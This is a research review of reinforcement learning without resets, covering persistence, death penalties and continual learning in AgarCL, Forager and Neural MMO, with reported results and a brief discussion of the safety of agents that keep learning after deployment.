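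These results fit poorly with the claim that agents need persistence. Persistence alone made learning worse, and a changing world undid much of the harm. Adding resets to the changing world improved the scores further. The agents seem to have lacked a variety of situations, which resets and a changing world both provide. The hunting and factory tasks give clearer evidence than salad-making, where a more dynamic world also contains more food.

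### When resets become rare

Sharma and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run and a simulated fish to reach a target, varying the interval between resets from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Both did much worse when resets were rare.

The cheetah's trouble came from the learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each situation from its estimate for the next one. Over a long run, this chain of estimates makes learning unstable. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps largely solved the problem without bringing back the resets, but the same fix failed for the fish. After reaching its target, the fish must swim away before it can practise reaching it again, whereas the cheetah can always keep running on its endless plain.

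One remedy is to train a second policy to undo the task so that the first can try again. Another, VaPRL, uses demonstrations to arrange the agent's practice into a curriculum. Sharma and colleagues tested both on EARL, a set of six simulated robot tasks with a reset only every 100,000 steps or more. The table gives the final scores on three of the tasks, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Training | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
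|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second policy to undo the task, rare resets | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL, rare resets | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard method, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mug task also provides the best evidence for persistence. Sharma and colleagues tested the trained policies from starting positions spread evenly over the whole table instead of the usual ones. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 percent of its performance. The policy trained alongside a second policy that undid the task lost 14.3 percent, and VaPRL's lost 2 percent. Agents that had to carry on from wherever their last attempt ended had learned to cope with more situations. This benefit depends on learning the task, and none of the agents with rare resets learned the peg task.

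Algorithms have improved since. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) presents RISC, a method that scored higher overall on EARL than any other reset-free method at the time.

### Mistakes an agent cannot undo

Undoing a task works only in a reversible world, where the agent can always find its way back. A corner of the grid is reversible in this sense because the agent can still leave, however long it has stayed there. Exploration cannot get an agent out of an irreversible state. Co-Reyes and colleagues' theoretical argument for dynamism excludes worlds with such states, and Sharma and colleagues handle them by letting the agent ask for outside help.

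The alternative is to avoid the trap. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that attempt this. Leave No Trace, by Eysenbach and colleagues, trains a policy to return to a usable state and avoids actions from which that policy is unlikely to recover. LiSP, by Lu and colleagues, uses a learned model of the world to plan around traps. It kept simulated robots running without resets while their target speed changed, although it was given recorded experience and the reward function in advance.

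### One life to finish a task

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested how agents trained with resets manage without them. Each agent trained in ordinary episodes, then had a single trial of up to 200,000 steps to complete the task once in a changed world. For example, wind pushed the agent sideways, or a running cheetah met hurdles for the first time.

Across four tasks with ten trials each, agents that kept learning during the trial succeeded in 19 of 40. In the windy world they succeeded only once. An agent blown off its usual path ended up in places it had never visited, where its value estimates were unreliable, and it could drift there for the rest of the trial. Adding the RND exploration bonus reduced the total to 15 of 40.

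Chen and colleagues did better with a method called QWALE. It trains a second network to distinguish the agent's earlier experience from its current experience, and rewards the agent for reaching states that resemble the earlier ones, especially those that had led to high rewards. This encourages an agent that has strayed into unfamiliar states to return to familiar ones. QWALE agents succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, and in the windy world half of them finished within about 1,700 steps.

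This is close to the test case for the narrower claim about persistence, in which an agent trained on short tasks then has to cope with a long run. Episodic training left the agents poor at recovering from mistakes, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because resets had meant the agents never needed to recover on their own. But a change to the learning method made up for most of the weakness without retraining the agents in a persistent world. The trials were also more forgiving than real life, since Chen and colleagues assumed that an agent could recover from any mistake.

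### What a crash costs when the agent carries on

Removing episodes can also change the stakes by accident. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. In the usual version of the task, a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses all later reward. They removed this ending but still stood the robot back up after each fall. In most runs, the robot earned more reward per step than before by repeatedly diving forward and falling, because diving is faster than hopping. Falling now lost the robot almost no reward, as with death for an agent that respawns at once. Farrahi and Mahmood restored the stakes with a penalty of 500 points per fall, and the robot learned to hop.

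Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, found the opposite error when a real vehicle learned to drive without human help. After each collision, a second policy returned the vehicle to a drivable position and it set off again. Standard methods nevertheless treat a collision as if no reward could follow it, although the vehicle loses only the rewards it misses during recovery. This adds a penalty that the designer never wrote into the reward. Honda and colleagues corrected the error by discounting the value after recovery by the time the recovery took. Their vehicle learned to drive substantially faster than it did with conventional value learning.

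### What resets contribute

Farrahi and Mahmood then removed the remaining resets from a simpler task, in which a robot arm with two joints earns 100 points for each target it reaches. The arm learned the task when it was reset every 50 steps, but without resets most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often sat still or stayed pressed against the limit of its base joint, much like the grid agents in their corners.

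To find out why, Farrahi and Mahmood replaced the arm's value estimates with random ones. The arm kept reaching targets by chance when they drew new estimates at every step, but stopped when they drew the estimates once and kept them fixed. This suggests that early exploration depends on the estimates changing and declines once they settle. They recovered the lost performance by making the policy more random whenever its results stalled or got worse, which also worked on a real robot. The learner can therefore supply some of the variety that Co-Reyes and colleagues got from a changing world.

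Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, isolated the benefit of resets by moving agents back to the start at random moments without erasing what they had learned. At moderate rates, resets cut long detours short, so agents found the goal more often. Agents also learned more from each success, because knowledge of a reward spreads backwards from the goal one state at a time and reaches the start sooner along short, direct paths. Resets that came too often sent agents back before they reached the goal.

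In a harder task, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, resets helped only when the valley was deep and the sole reward was at the top. When the car could find the goal easily or received a reward signal at every step, resets made little difference or were slightly harmful.

On a grid with a cliff, resets sped up learning but didn't change the final route, whereas a lower discount factor made the best route longer and safer. This is limited evidence that persistence affects how quickly agents learn but not what they learn, because Zhou and colleagues' resets moved only the agent, in worlds with nothing to eat, build or destroy. A reset that also restores the world removes consequences the agent might otherwise learn from. Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent unaware of such a reset may even see the world as inconsistent, because a resource it has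 used up reappears for no apparent reason.

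## Death that leaves the world running in AgarCL

A reset usually restores both the agent and the world. In AgarCL, the cell-swallowing game of Mohamed and colleagues, death restores only the agent.

The game copies Agar.io, an online game in which each player steers a circular cell around a walled arena. The agent starts with a mass of 25. It gains 1 unit for each food pellet it eats, and when it swallows a smaller cell it gains that cell's whole mass. It also loses 0.2 percent of its mass every second. Growing protects it from other cells but slows it down:

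speed = 100 / mass^0.439

A cell of mass 1,000 moves at about a fifth of the speed of a new one and has to eat two pellets a second to stay the same size. The agent sees the game as a picture that zooms out as its cell grows. It can split its cell to launch half of it at faster prey, or eject some of its mass. The arena also holds ten viruses, which burst some cells into pieces and are eaten by others, depending on the cell's size. Eight rival cells, called bots, follow fixed scripts. Some hunt anything smaller than themselves, while others only gather pellets.

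A swallowed agent reappears at once with a mass of 25. If a bot of mass 500 swallows the agent at mass 400, the agent then has to share the arena with a bot of mass 900. The bot is also slower than before, at about a fifth of the agent's new speed, so a careful agent can outrun it. A player that eats several viruses in quick succession is punished by shrinking faster, and dying doesn't cancel this penalty.

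### Why death is not a free restart

The reward at each step is the change in the agent's mass:

R = mass now − mass one step earlier

An agent that dies at mass 400 and respawns at its starting mass of 25 receives 25 − 400 = −375 points. This follows the equation in Mohamed and colleagues' paper. AgarCL's *Environment Details* gives the same formula and sets any extra death penalty to zero by default. The paper's text reverses the subtraction, describing the reward as mass at death minus starting mass. That would give the agent a 375-point bonus for dying, which contradicts the paper's stated aim of discouraging death as a free reset.

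Without that loss, an agent could earn more reward by dying. A large cell is slow and shrinks quickly, so it struggles to earn more points, while a small cell is fast and loses almost nothing. An agent that repeatedly grew from a mass of 25 to 400 and died would earn 375 points per life. Counting the loss brings the total for each such life to zero. More generally, the undiscounted rewards over any period add up to the agent's final mass minus its initial mass.

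An agent that expects to regrow after dying loses less than 375 points overall. PPO, the most successful algorithm in most of these experiments, used a discount factor of 0.995. With that discount factor, an agent that fell from mass 400 to 25, stayed there for 200 decisions and then returned straight to 400 would lose about 237 points, or 375 × (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). An agent that dies at mass 25 loses nothing, so death has no stakes for an agent until it has learned to grow.

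### Failure in the full game

Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each possible action and usually picks the one with the highest value. PPO adjusts the policy directly, in limited steps. SAC also learns a policy, but gives it a bonus for staying somewhat random. Each algorithm had ten runs of 160 million frames, each about a month of continuous play.

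None of the three algorithms learned to play well. The final scores averaged 4 for DQN, 8 for PPO and 22 for SAC, compared with 0.06 for an agent that acted at random. These scores appear to be running totals of reward, in which case even the SAC agents ended up less than twice their starting size. The game can be played well, since one of the researchers outgrew every opponent within 5,000 steps.

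The agents' short-sightedness may be part of the reason. They made 15 decisions per second of game time, so with a discount factor of 0.995, a reward one minute away kept only about 1 percent of its weight. DQN and SAC used 0.99, which discounts later rewards even more. PPO's training also rescaled the rewards and clipped them at a fixed limit, so losing a very large cell may have counted for no more than losing a medium-sized one.

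Tuning is another possible reason. Learning algorithms have settings, such as the size of each adjustment, that researchers normally choose by trying several values and keeping the best. A task that never ends has no natural point to compare them. Mohamed and colleagues instead used the settings that had worked best in a simpler game without bots or shrinkage. They found that PPO often collapsed when they moved its settings from one small game to another, so it may have done worse in the full game than it would have with settings chosen for that game.

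### What the mini-games isolate

To find out what makes the full game difficult, Mohamed and colleagues built smaller games that each contain a few of its features. The first six have no rivals or viruses. The table compares the best of the three algorithms with a human player. The runs with and without resets differ in length, so the scores are best compared with the human's.

| Mini-game | With resets: best algorithm / human | Without resets: best algorithm / human |
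|---|---|---|
| 1. Pellets along a square path | 642 / 700 | 619 / 700 |
| 2. The same, with shrinkage | 398 / 682 | 2 / 682 |
| 3. As in 2, starting at mass 1,000 | 298 / 612 | −975 / −480 |
| 4. Scattered pellets | 1,189 / 2,876 | 21,997 / 23,000 |
| 5. The same, with shrinkage | 650 / 1,600 | 4,018 / 7,215 |
| 6. As in 5, starting at mass 1,000 | 812 / 1,452 | 5,064 / 7,215 |

On the square path, shrinkage alone cut the best score to little more than half the human's. Removing the resets as well made performance much worse. An agent that strayed from the path and lost sight of it had to find it again without help, much like the grid agents that got stuck in corners. The score of −975 corresponds to a cell shrinking from 1,000 to 25.

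With pellets scattered everywhere, the best algorithm came closer to the human's score without resets than with them. A lost agent could usually see food, so it didn't need a reset to find some. This advantage depended on plenty of food. When Mohamed and colleagues cut the number of pellets from 500 to 250, PPO's score without resets fell from 4,018 to 144 in the fifth game and from 5,064 to −618 in the sixth. Scarcity here left the agents with too few rewards to learn from, rather than pushing them toward cleverer foraging.

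Other mini-games added a single rival, and each episode ended when the agent was eaten or time ran out. In a large arena, PPO learned to avoid a hunting bot while gathering pellets, and scored 1,037. It scored 429 with a bot that only gathered pellets. That bot competed constantly for food, so the difference in scores doesn't show that danger made the agent learn more. In a smaller arena with fewer pellets, PPO failed against both bots. No algorithm learned the obvious plan of outgrowing the rival and then eating it.

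The last mini-game tested whether agents could learn a plan that loses reward before gaining it. The agent, at mass 3,000, faced a motionless bot of mass 5,000 across a line of viruses. It could win by ejecting mass into the viruses until they burst the bot, then eating the pieces. All three algorithms learned to stand still. Ejecting mass lowers the reward immediately, and a random agent lost 2,319 points, so doing nothing was much better than most of what an untrained agent would try. The human player scored 870.

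### The case for never-ending learning

AgarCL's designers wanted a world where an agent would always have more to learn. The usual argument for agents that keep learning is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so no agent can store the best policy for every situation. An agent does better to use its limited capacity for the situations it currently faces, and to relearn as they change. In AgarCL, for example, a small network might have room to play well as a small, fast cell or a large, slow one, but not both. It would then have to adapt each time its cell grew or died.

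Many famous test problems are small worlds by comparison. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forager* that the standard Atari games need only 128 bytes of working memory, while a well-known network for playing them has over 1.7 million weights. With that much capacity, an agent can plausibly find a good policy and stop learning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has come to treat all learning as a search that ends with a solution. They want researchers to also study learning as adaptation, which has no end point.

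Silver and Sutton make a related case in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", for different reasons. They argue that agents trained on human data will run out of good data and struggle to go beyond what people already know. An agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions creates new data as it improves. They also want its rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, such as a health adviser's effect on a user's resting heart rate, rather than from a person's judgement of whether its advice sounds good.

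These arguments are reasons to want continual learning, but they don't establish whether current algorithms can keep learning for long periods. Researchers can use AgarCL to test that.

### Stopping and continuing both cause trouble

To test whether continual learning helps, Mohamed and colleagues needed agents that had already learned something. They made the game easier by raising the number of pellets from 500 to 1,024 and making food and viruses return five times as often. PPO then learned a reasonable policy. The researchers copied the policy after 32 million and 48 million steps and let the copies keep playing without further learning. Both did well at first, but their performance later collapsed.

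They also report that frozen policies did not deteriorate in the same way with four bots instead of eight, and conclude that the more complex world creates the need for continual learning. But in a supplementary test with four bots and 500 pellets, the policy frozen at 32 million steps also collapsed. They suspect that the other frozen policy would have collapsed if they had waited longer, so having fewer bots may only have delayed the collapse.

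The cause of the collapse is also unclear. AgarCL's rules and the bots' scripts never change, so a large enough network with a good memory might play well forever without further learning. These policies may have met combinations of sizes and rivals that they could not handle. Alternatively, a frozen agent may get stuck in a corner, whereas an agent that is still learning eventually changes its behaviour and gets out. Both explanations involve a world that doesn't reset, but only the first involves a world too big for the agent.

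Continuing to learn did not solve the problem either. In the same easier game, ordinary PPO began to get worse before 100 million frames. One possible cause is loss of plasticity, in which a neural network gradually becomes less able to learn new things over long training. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this loss, including units that stop responding to any input and the disappearance of useful properties of the network's random starting weights.

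Mohamed and colleagues added three remedies to PPO:

- Shrink and Perturb multiplies every weight by 0.4 and adds a small random amount, in this case every 500,000 steps.
- ReDo looks for units that are nearly inactive and gives them fresh incoming weights, in this case every 2 million steps.
- Continual Backpropagation keeps track of how useful each unit is and steadily replaces a few of the least useful ones.

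PPO alone finished with an average score of 763. Shrink and Perturb raised this to 2,074, Continual Backpropagation to 3,676 and ReDo to 4,234, and the late decline disappeared. The spread across each method's ten runs was about as large as its average. The improvement is consistent with loss of plasticity contributing to PPO's decline, but Mohamed and colleagues did not measure how much of the decline it explained.

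In the harder game, with 500 pellets and slower regrowth, agents showed little sign of learning even with these remedies. The researchers conclude that the main obstacles are probably exploration and credit assignment (working out which earlier actions led to a later reward). Keeping the network able to learn is not enough if the agent has never discovered how to grow.

### Continual learning in a simpler world

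Tang and colleagues studied the same problem in Forager, a grid world where an agent gathers mushrooms and cannot die. One version has two patches, one where some mushrooms are worth eating and one where everything is harmful. From time to time, the good patch becomes the bad one without warning. The researchers ran each method 30 times, for 10 million steps per run.

PPO got steadily worse as the switches continued. A penalty for letting the network's weights drift far from their starting values prevented this, but the agent still gathered much less than a search program that knew the location and value of everything. Giving PPO memory through a recurrent network helped more. This version came close to the search program and showed no loss of plasticity. When Tang and colleagues froze it halfway through, its performance dropped sharply, so it had been relearning after the switches.

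The Forager result is a clearer success for continual learning than anything in AgarCL, where adding a recurrent network to PPO did not consistently improve results. The difference may lie in what the agents had to remember. A Forager agent benefits from knowing which patch it is in and what the last few mushrooms were worth, while an AgarCL agent must also learn to grow, avoid rivals and control a body that handles differently at every size.

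Tang and colleagues then built a harder version with four patches. After the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and a new one with a different value replaces it, so the agent's success keeps changing the task. After 10 million steps, no learning agent did better than a simple search program with the same limited view.

The agents in both worlds learned from a single stream of experience, as an animal does. Training usually runs many copies of the world at once instead, and Tang and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces loss of plasticity. The ForageWorld agents, for instance, learned to forage reliably with the help of many parallel copies. Long-lived agents might need less protection against loss of plasticity if they could share experience with other agents.

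### Learning after deployment

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) applies the big world argument to systems already in use. Developers normally train an agent, freeze it and release it, then retrain it when its performance slips. The paper argues that an agent should keep learning if it cannot learn the best policy in advance and still receives a trustworthy reward after release. It accepts that some agents can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game.

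They list four reasons why a released agent's situation changes: its own actions change the world, the world changes by itself, people change what they want from the agent, and the agent meets things that training never included. AgarCL gives a simple example of the first, since an agent that gets eaten makes the cell that ate it bigger.

Their main evidence comes from two companies. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses developers' reactions to its code suggestions to update the model that produces them, in cycles of one and a half to two hours. After Cursor introduced this training, the tool made 21 percent fewer suggestions and developers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn from each result as it arrived. Lyft tested the new system by repeatedly switching between it and the old one, and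 estimated that it added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

Both cases show that learning after release can be useful, but they are much easier than AgarCL. Cursor's system learns from the immediate response to each suggestion and handles over 400 million requests a day, so it has little need to connect an action with a distant result. Its frequent updates could also count as fast retraining, and the reported results do not separate the gains from continual updating from the gains of training on user feedback at all. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can be a form of continual learning, but prefer agents that decide for themselves when and how to update.

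Safety is a serious objection to letting agents keep learning after release. Developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly beforehand, but an agent that keeps learning may later behave in ways they never tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can also become unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. The AgarCL results support both sides, because the frozen policies collapsed and the agent that kept learning also declined. Silver and Sutton, who favour long-lived agents, acknowledge that such agents give people fewer opportunities to step in.

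*Physical AI* (2026) recommends a more cautious approach for robots, in which they gather experience continuously but developers release changes only after testing them. Developers would update a copy of the robot's policy offline, check it on old and new tasks and against safety limits, and install it only if it passed. The robot's learning would persist, but its policy would stay fixed between updates.

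Agents built on language models can also learn without changing their weights. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) considers assistants that do a series of tasks for a user and can keep memories or written skills between tasks. The user moves on after giving feedback, so the assistant cannot attempt the same task again. In this respect it is closer to an AgarCL agent than to an agent with resets. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether an agent that learns only through the limited text that fits in its context will explore well enough, or trace results back to the actions that caused them.

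## Survival in a crowded world and Neural MMO

Unlike the scripted rivals in AgarCL, every rival in Neural MMO, OpenAI's survival game, is also learning. Food is scarce because other agents have eaten it. In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) used the game to study how the number of competitors affects what agents learn. They modelled it on massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), in which large numbers of people play in one lasting world.

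### Food, water and fighting

The map is a grid of tiles. Forest tiles hold food, stone blocks the way and lava kills. An agent starts at the edge of the map with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. It uses one unit of food and one of water per tick, the game's time step. It gains 5 food by stepping onto a forest tile and 5 water by stepping next to water. Without food it loses one health per tick, and without water it loses another. An agent that does nothing therefore dies after about 37 ticks.

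Water never runs out, but a forest tile turns to scrub when an agent eats from it. The scrub has a 2.5 percent chance of regrowing on each tick, so regrowth takes 40 ticks on average. At that rate a tile supplies at most one unit of food every eight ticks, and each agent needs at least eight tiles. A lone agent can find these easily, but 128 agents need more than a thousand tiles between them, and each has to reach food before the others eat it.

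Agents can also attack one another in three ways:

- A melee attack does 10 damage to an adjacent agent, enough to kill a healthy one outright.
- A ranged attack does 2 damage from up to two tiles away.
- A mage attack does 1 damage from up to three tiles away and freezes the target for two ticks, so the attacker can escape or move in.

Each point of damage also transfers a unit of food and a unit of water to the attacker, so a melee kill yields as much food as two forest tiles. Newcomers are immune for their first 15 ticks, because otherwise agents could wait at the edge and kill them on arrival. In the foraging experiments, attacks had no effect. In the main combat experiments, the game picked targets automatically, and agents learned only where to move and which attack to use.

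Agents receive one point for each tick they stay alive. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, an agent that does nothing until it dies earns a discounted total of about 31 points, compared with 100 for one that lives forever. Since every reward is the same, the value of a situation is a discounted estimate of how long the agent has left to live. Suarez and colleagues could also train good agents without discounting, but training was less stable.

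### One tick of the training loop

On each tick, every world goes through the same steps:

1. If the world holds fewer agents than its cap, the server adds one at a random place on the edge of the map.
2. Each agent observes the 15 by 15 block of tiles around it, including the health, food and water of any agents there, and chooses a move and an attack.
3. The server carries out these actions, updates each agent's food, water and health, and gives out the rewards.
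4. The server removes any agent whose health has reached zero.
5. Each patch of scrub gets its chance to regrow.

Once the worlds have produced enough experience, the training program adjusts the policies, using the lives of agents from all of them.

When an agent dies, a newcomer takes its place, but the map and the surviving agents don't reset, so the tiles the dead agent ate stay bare until they regrow. The newcomer's points don't count towards the dead agent's return. Unlike in AgarCL, an agent that dies therefore loses all its expected future points.

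### Why lifetimes are not comparable across worlds

Suarez and colleagues ran each experiment on 100 worlds at once and compared population caps of 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents per world. The agents belonged to one, two, four or eight separately trained populations, which the researchers also call species. Agents of one species shared a set of weights, and each species trained for the same number of lifetimes.

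Average lifetime is the obvious measure of success because the agents are trained to extend it, but it depends on an agent's neighbours as well as its own skill. A mediocre forager alone in the world may outlive a very good one that competes for food with 127 others just as good.

A follow-up paper, *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021), compares two hand-written programs and shows that average lifetime can be a misleading measure of ability. One program only forages, while the other forages in the same way but can also attack agents it estimates to be weaker and flee from stronger ones. On small maps the forager lived 252 ticks on average and the fighter only 77, because each shared the map with copies of itself. Similarly, learning agents can become more capable while their average lifetime falls, because their neighbours have learned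 to kill.

For the 2019 experiments, Suarez and colleagues borrowed a method from commercial MMOs, whose operators sometimes move players from several servers onto one. They placed agents from two training runs in the same worlds, so that both groups faced the same maps, shortages and rivals, and compared how long each group lived. The agents trained under the higher population cap consistently lived longer, however many agents the merged world allowed.

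Suarez and colleagues report that agents from small populations coped badly with stronger competition even when the number of agents was similar, which suggests that they did not lose only because they had never experienced a crowd. It is less clear which feature of the larger worlds helped, because the number of species doubled each time the cap did. Agents under the highest cap had therefore also trained against the widest variety of opponents.

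### Crowding and exploration

Suarez and colleagues varied the two factors independently on one fixed map. Agents covered more of the map as their number rose, which the researchers attribute entirely to the presence of other agents.

The researchers also calculated how an agent's value estimate would change if a second agent stood on each surrounding tile. After only a few minutes of training, the results formed a bull's-eye pattern, which the researchers interpret as agents learning to avoid one another.

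In 2021, Suarez and colleagues repeated the population experiment without combat, training agents for one day under each of three caps.

| Population cap in training | Average lifetime (ticks) | Average distance travelled from the start (tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

Agents trained in small populations foraged only near their starting points. When the researchers raised the population cap in testing, these agents overcrowded the area and starved. Agents from the largest population travelled twice as far as those from the smallest, but this result is harder to interpret because they also lived two and a half times as long and so had more time to travel. A day of training may also have provided more experience in the crowded worlds, because each tick produces data from more agents.

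Crowding had a much weaker effect on exploration in 2019, when the maps were randomised. Populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored well, though agents trained in larger populations still won the tournaments. An agent that keeps meeting new maps has to search for food even when it is alone, so crowding gives it less extra reason to explore. Suarez and colleagues suggest that in this game, exploring the map is easier than learning a policy that performs well against competitors.

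Agents can also memorise a good route on a fixed map, because they can observe their own coordinates. In the 2021 experiments, agents trained on a single map lived 66 ticks on average during training but only 53 on unseen maps. With 32 training maps, the difference almost disappeared. The clearest evidence that crowding drives exploration therefore comes from training on a fixed map, where what agents learn is least likely to transfer.

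### How species divided the map

On the fixed map, a single species tended to follow one long path into the interior. Eight species followed many shorter paths, and different species foraged in different regions. Suarez and colleagues call this niche formation, by analogy with animal species that avoid competition by living in different places or eating different things.

The paper attributes this to the weights that members of a species share. An agent cannot outcompete members of its own species, because any improvement in its policy also improves theirs. The species therefore does best in a region with enough food for all its members and few outsiders.

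The researchers also suggest that other species force each one to find a single advantageous skill. The maps give little support for this because they show where each species went, and two species could forage the same way in different regions. When the researchers added combat, the separation became less clear. They suggest that species might specialise in ways of fighting instead, but they did not show this.

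### Crowding is not persistence

Neural MMO is limited evidence for the claim that agents need stakes and persistence, because every world in the 2019 experiments had both. Agents died for good, and the world didn't reset. The experiments varied the number of agents and the number of species, so they cannot show that persistence caused any of the results. Testing that would require comparing worlds that reset with worlds that don't, with the same caps and rewards in both.

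The later experiments suggest that the effects of competition don't require a world that never resets. By 2021 most experiments used 128 by 128 maps and runs of 1,024 ticks, after which training moved to another map. Agents in these runs still learned to forage, explore and fight. However, each run lasted many times the average lifetime of most of these agents, so newcomers still entered a world that earlier agents had changed.

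Newcomers did not inherit much, though. With a 2.5 percent chance of regrowth per tick, 99 percent of eaten tiles have recovered after about 180 ticks, and agents in the basic game build nothing that lasts. Newcomers mainly inherit a set of rivals already in position. Agents also cannot help a food source recover sooner by sparing it, since stepping onto a forest tile always strips it and the chance of regrowth never changes. The game therefore cannot produce this kind of restraint, which would be the clearest sign that persistence affects what agents learn.

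Crowding makes survival harder without increasing the stakes. For agents of equal skill, a crowded world is more dangerous, so each agent has less future reward to lose by dying. This fits the view that a hard enough task matters more than mortality, although nobody ran the same crowded worlds without a penalty for dying.

In 2021, Suarez and colleagues also compared agents trained on small maps in runs of 1,024 ticks with agents trained on much larger maps in runs of 8,192 ticks. When both groups were tested on the large maps, the agents from the short runs lived longer, at 73 ticks against 57, and travelled about twice as far. This is only weak evidence against the idea that longer runs produce better survivors, because training on the large maps was less stable and used smaller batches of data. Each group was also tested among copies of itself, so comparing their lifetimes is unreliable.

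### Competition as a curriculum magnifier

Suarez and colleagues call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", where a curriculum is a series of challenges that lead from simple skills to harder ones. Competition pushes agents to use whatever opportunities the world contains, but in a world with few opportunities they soon have nothing left to learn. The researchers compare this with natural habitats. Animals compete in both deserts and jungles, but jungles produce more biodiversity.

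The 2021 version of the game offered more to learn. Agents could improve their skills through practice, and computer-controlled characters roamed the map, some carrying armour. The only reward signal was a penalty of one point for dying. Agents first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another, and finally to pick out the passive characters, which don't fight back and drop armour when killed. Suarez and colleagues attribute this progression to an autocurriculum, the process that also produces arms races between two competing teams.

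This is what we would expect from the magnifier argument, since agents can only learn to hunt for armour in a world that contains some. But it is not a controlled test, which would vary both the number of competitors and the richness of the world. Without that, it's hard to know how much of the progression came from competition and how much from some skills being easier to learn than others. An agent facing only computer-controlled characters might also learn to forage before it learned to hunt.

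Competition also did not produce much cooperation. Agents in teams of four with shared rewards learned nothing significant until Suarez and colleagues stopped teammates from hurting each other and added a reward for attacking. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs, which the researchers did not consider a sophisticated strategy.

### Professions and a market

One response was to build a richer world. In *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO*, Suarez and Isola added eight professions, each of which makes goods that other professions need. Agents can buy and sell these goods on a market that covers the whole map. Better tools lead to better goods, so trade can lead to more trade. The designers built in these reasons to specialise, but agents still had to learn that specialising was worthwhile.

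A public competition in 2022 used a version of the game with professions and trade, and drew about 500 participants and more than 1,600 submissions (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023, *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge*). Each match had 16 teams of eight agents. A team received half a point for every opponent it killed, and the team whose last member survived longest received 10 points. From tick 240, a damaging fog closed in from the edges, shrinking the safe area. The fog prevented teams from settling down, so these matches were far from a persistent world.

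Most participants tried to secure the 10 points by avoiding fights. The winner's agents instead hunted other teams, and Liu and colleagues argue that this made them much stronger than the cautious teams by the time fighting became unavoidable. The fog made hiding a poor long-term plan, though caution was reasonable for an agent that expected to be able to hide.

The organisers were surprised to find what they call human-like trading. Agents tended to keep weapons and healing items for themselves. Asking prices for weapons usually rose with quality, but sellers sometimes cut the price of the best tools. Some of this may simply be because agents can carry only a limited number of items and sell some to make room. The entries also included hand-written programs and agents trained by imitation, so the market as a whole did not emerge from survival rewards alone.

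### From survival to assigned tasks

Even the best entries did not learn to use all of the game's systems, and agents within a team specialised only a little. In *Neural MMO 2.0*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) think this was probably because the survival objective was so broad that a few strategies always worked best, whatever else the game offered. They added a system that gives each agent its own task, such as reaching a place or obtaining a full set of equipment, with partial credit for progress.

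This qualifies the magnifier argument somewhat. A world can contain much to learn and plenty of competition, but agents may still ignore most of what they could learn if they can survive well enough without it. The reward also affects which opportunities are worth pursuing.

*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested the new system. Each agent received a task at the start of an episode on a new map. A language model converted the code defining the task into a list of numbers, which the agent's policy took as input. Participants had 1,297 practice tasks, and the organisers scored their agents on 63 mostly harder ones. In the final, where the best entries played in the same worlds, the top policy completed 25 percent of its tasks, compared with 6 percent for the organisers'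 baseline.

The top policy had completed only 17 percent in the earlier round, where all 128 agents were copies of itself. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents get in the way, so a good policy can look worse when it plays against itself. Lifetimes are misleading for the same reason.

Survival still mattered a great deal. Across 86 submissions, the rankings by average lifespan and by completed tasks had a correlation of 0.91. An agent that lives longer has more time to finish its task, and many of the skills that help it survive also help it finish the task.

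The winners' training choices provide some of the most direct evidence about stakes on this platform. The baseline included an option that reduced the harm some agents suffered from hunger and thirst, so that they would live longer in training and collect more rewards. Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, whose entry tied for first place, left this option out because they found that it made agents more likely to die in the evaluation. They also let games continue when fewer than eight agents were left, instead of ending them early, because the late stages contained rewards for difficult tasks. Both choices fit the claim that stakes and longer-lasting worlds help, but Gao and Li give no figures for either effect. The evaluation also had full hunger damage, so agents trained with it may have done better only because they had practised under the same rules.

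In another entry, Kun Zhang meant to penalise death, but a coding error gave agents a bonus of 0.02 points for dying. The entry still came fourth and clearly beat the baseline. Completing a task earned 3 points, and a dead agent can't complete any, so agents still had more to lose than to gain by dying.

### Faster worlds and new proposals

Later work has made the platform more varied and much faster. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) turned Neural MMO into a collection of smaller games and trained a single set of weights to play several of them. This moved the research further from the original single, continuing world and closer to training on many separate tasks.

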